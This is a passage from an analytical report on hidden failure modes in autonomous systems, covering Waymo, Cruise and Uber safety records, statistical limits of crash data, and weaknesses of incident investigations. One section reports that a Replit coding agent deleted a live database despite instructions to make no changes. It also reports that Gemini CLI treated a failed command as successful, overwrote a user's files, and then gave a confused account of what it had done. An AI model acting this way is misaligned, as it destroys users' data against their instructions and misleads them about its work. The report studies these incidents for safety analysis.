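Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that testing with trained specialists would continue. Keeping the cars away from a situation protects people even before anyone knows why the software fails there. But this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides because of safety problems, so the first pause and any repairs that followed had not been enough.

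### Coding agents that destroyed data

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works by issuing text commands. Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, so it planned to create a new folder first and then move the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

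*Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database states that move commands overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen when the destination folder doesn't exist, because a move command may then treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. The first file takes that name, and each later file replaces the one before it.

The agent therefore assumed that a failed command had succeeded. In effect, it planned as if each action had only one outcome, although no designer had removed the possibility of failure from a written model. Failing to create a folder is harmless in itself, and the agent could have detected the failure by listing the folder's contents before moving anything. It could also have made the mistake recoverable by copying the files and checking the copies before deleting the originals.

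The evidence comes from a single user, posting as anuraag2601, who published the story in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread its move commands as successful. It also wrote that the files were now in "an unknown location", which doesn't fit the finding that most of them had been overwritten. A language model explaining its own mistake is guessing from the text in front of it, so such explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model.

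In the same month, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions to make no changes. Lemkin later restored the data, and Replit announced that it would keep live databases separate from those used in development. This case is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because the agent may have foreseen the loss and gone ahead anyway.

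### A good average can hide a blind spot

None of these cases shows how safe the systems are overall. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is much better evidence about average safety than a handful of incidents, but it doesn't rule out a serious weakness in one situation.

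Suppose that a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere except in one rare situation, where its rate is 100 times the human average:

| Share of miles in the rare situation | Overall reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72% |

If the situation makes up one mile in 10,000, the overall figure changes by only one percentage point. That change would be hard to detect statistically, even though a road worker in the closed lane would be in great danger. The figure also counts only crashes with injuries. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected the result even if the analysis had covered November.

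Smaller records provide even less information about rare events. According to the law firm's report, the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. At the usual 95% confidence level, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million. The count is also uncertain. NHTSA later examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or types of driving.

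Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. In 37 earlier crashes and incidents across the fleet, a test car had struck something only twice, a post and a parked car. Neither collision pointed to a problem with pedestrians. Because human operators had been on board to take over, this record measured the software and the operators together, and could not show how the software would perform when the operator was looking away.

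### Why incident reports are hard to learn from

Investigators study accidents but rarely study omissions that did no harm. Suppose 1,000 systems each leave out a possible outcome, and five of them have an accident because of it. An investigator who looks only at the accidents will find an omission in every case, even though only 0.5% of the omissions led to an accident. The cases in this section show that incomplete predictions can contribute to serious harm, but not how often they do or whether determinization is riskier than sampling.

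Hindsight makes it difficult to judge whether designers should have included an outcome. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the crash scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". As with the asbestos and the patches of street, the probability depends on how narrowly one describes the outcome. A Nissan is very unlikely to hit a pedestrian and throw her in front of a particular driverless car, but it is much more likely that someone will fall into the car's lane, or that a person will be under the car after a collision. A fairer test is what people knew at the time. Uber clearly knew about the hazard that its software handled badly, since it trained its operators for that hazard.

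Most accidents also have several causes, each of which may have been necessary. In Tempe, better path prediction, an attentive operator or the Volvo's own braking system might each have prevented the death. Someone counting accidents "caused by a blind spot" could reasonably include this one or, following the NTSB's finding of probable cause, leave it out, so totals from different investigators may not be comparable.

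Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Exponent's review is heavily redacted in places, and Koopman recommends assuming that it and the law firm's report present Cruise as favorably as possible. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the law firm represented General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash has a similar weakness, because Uber ran it on its own software. A replay of the crash that prompted the repairs is also an easy test, since the engineers already know what the software must handle.

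Even the NTSB's account covers the software's predictions much more fully than its planning. It doesn't list the plans the software compared or explain why it chose one over the others. To find out how much a single omission mattered, engineers would have to rerun the original software on the recorded data with only the missing outcome added. They would then have to repeat the test on ordinary trips to see how often the change made the car brake unnecessarily. Outsiders can't do this without the company's software and data.
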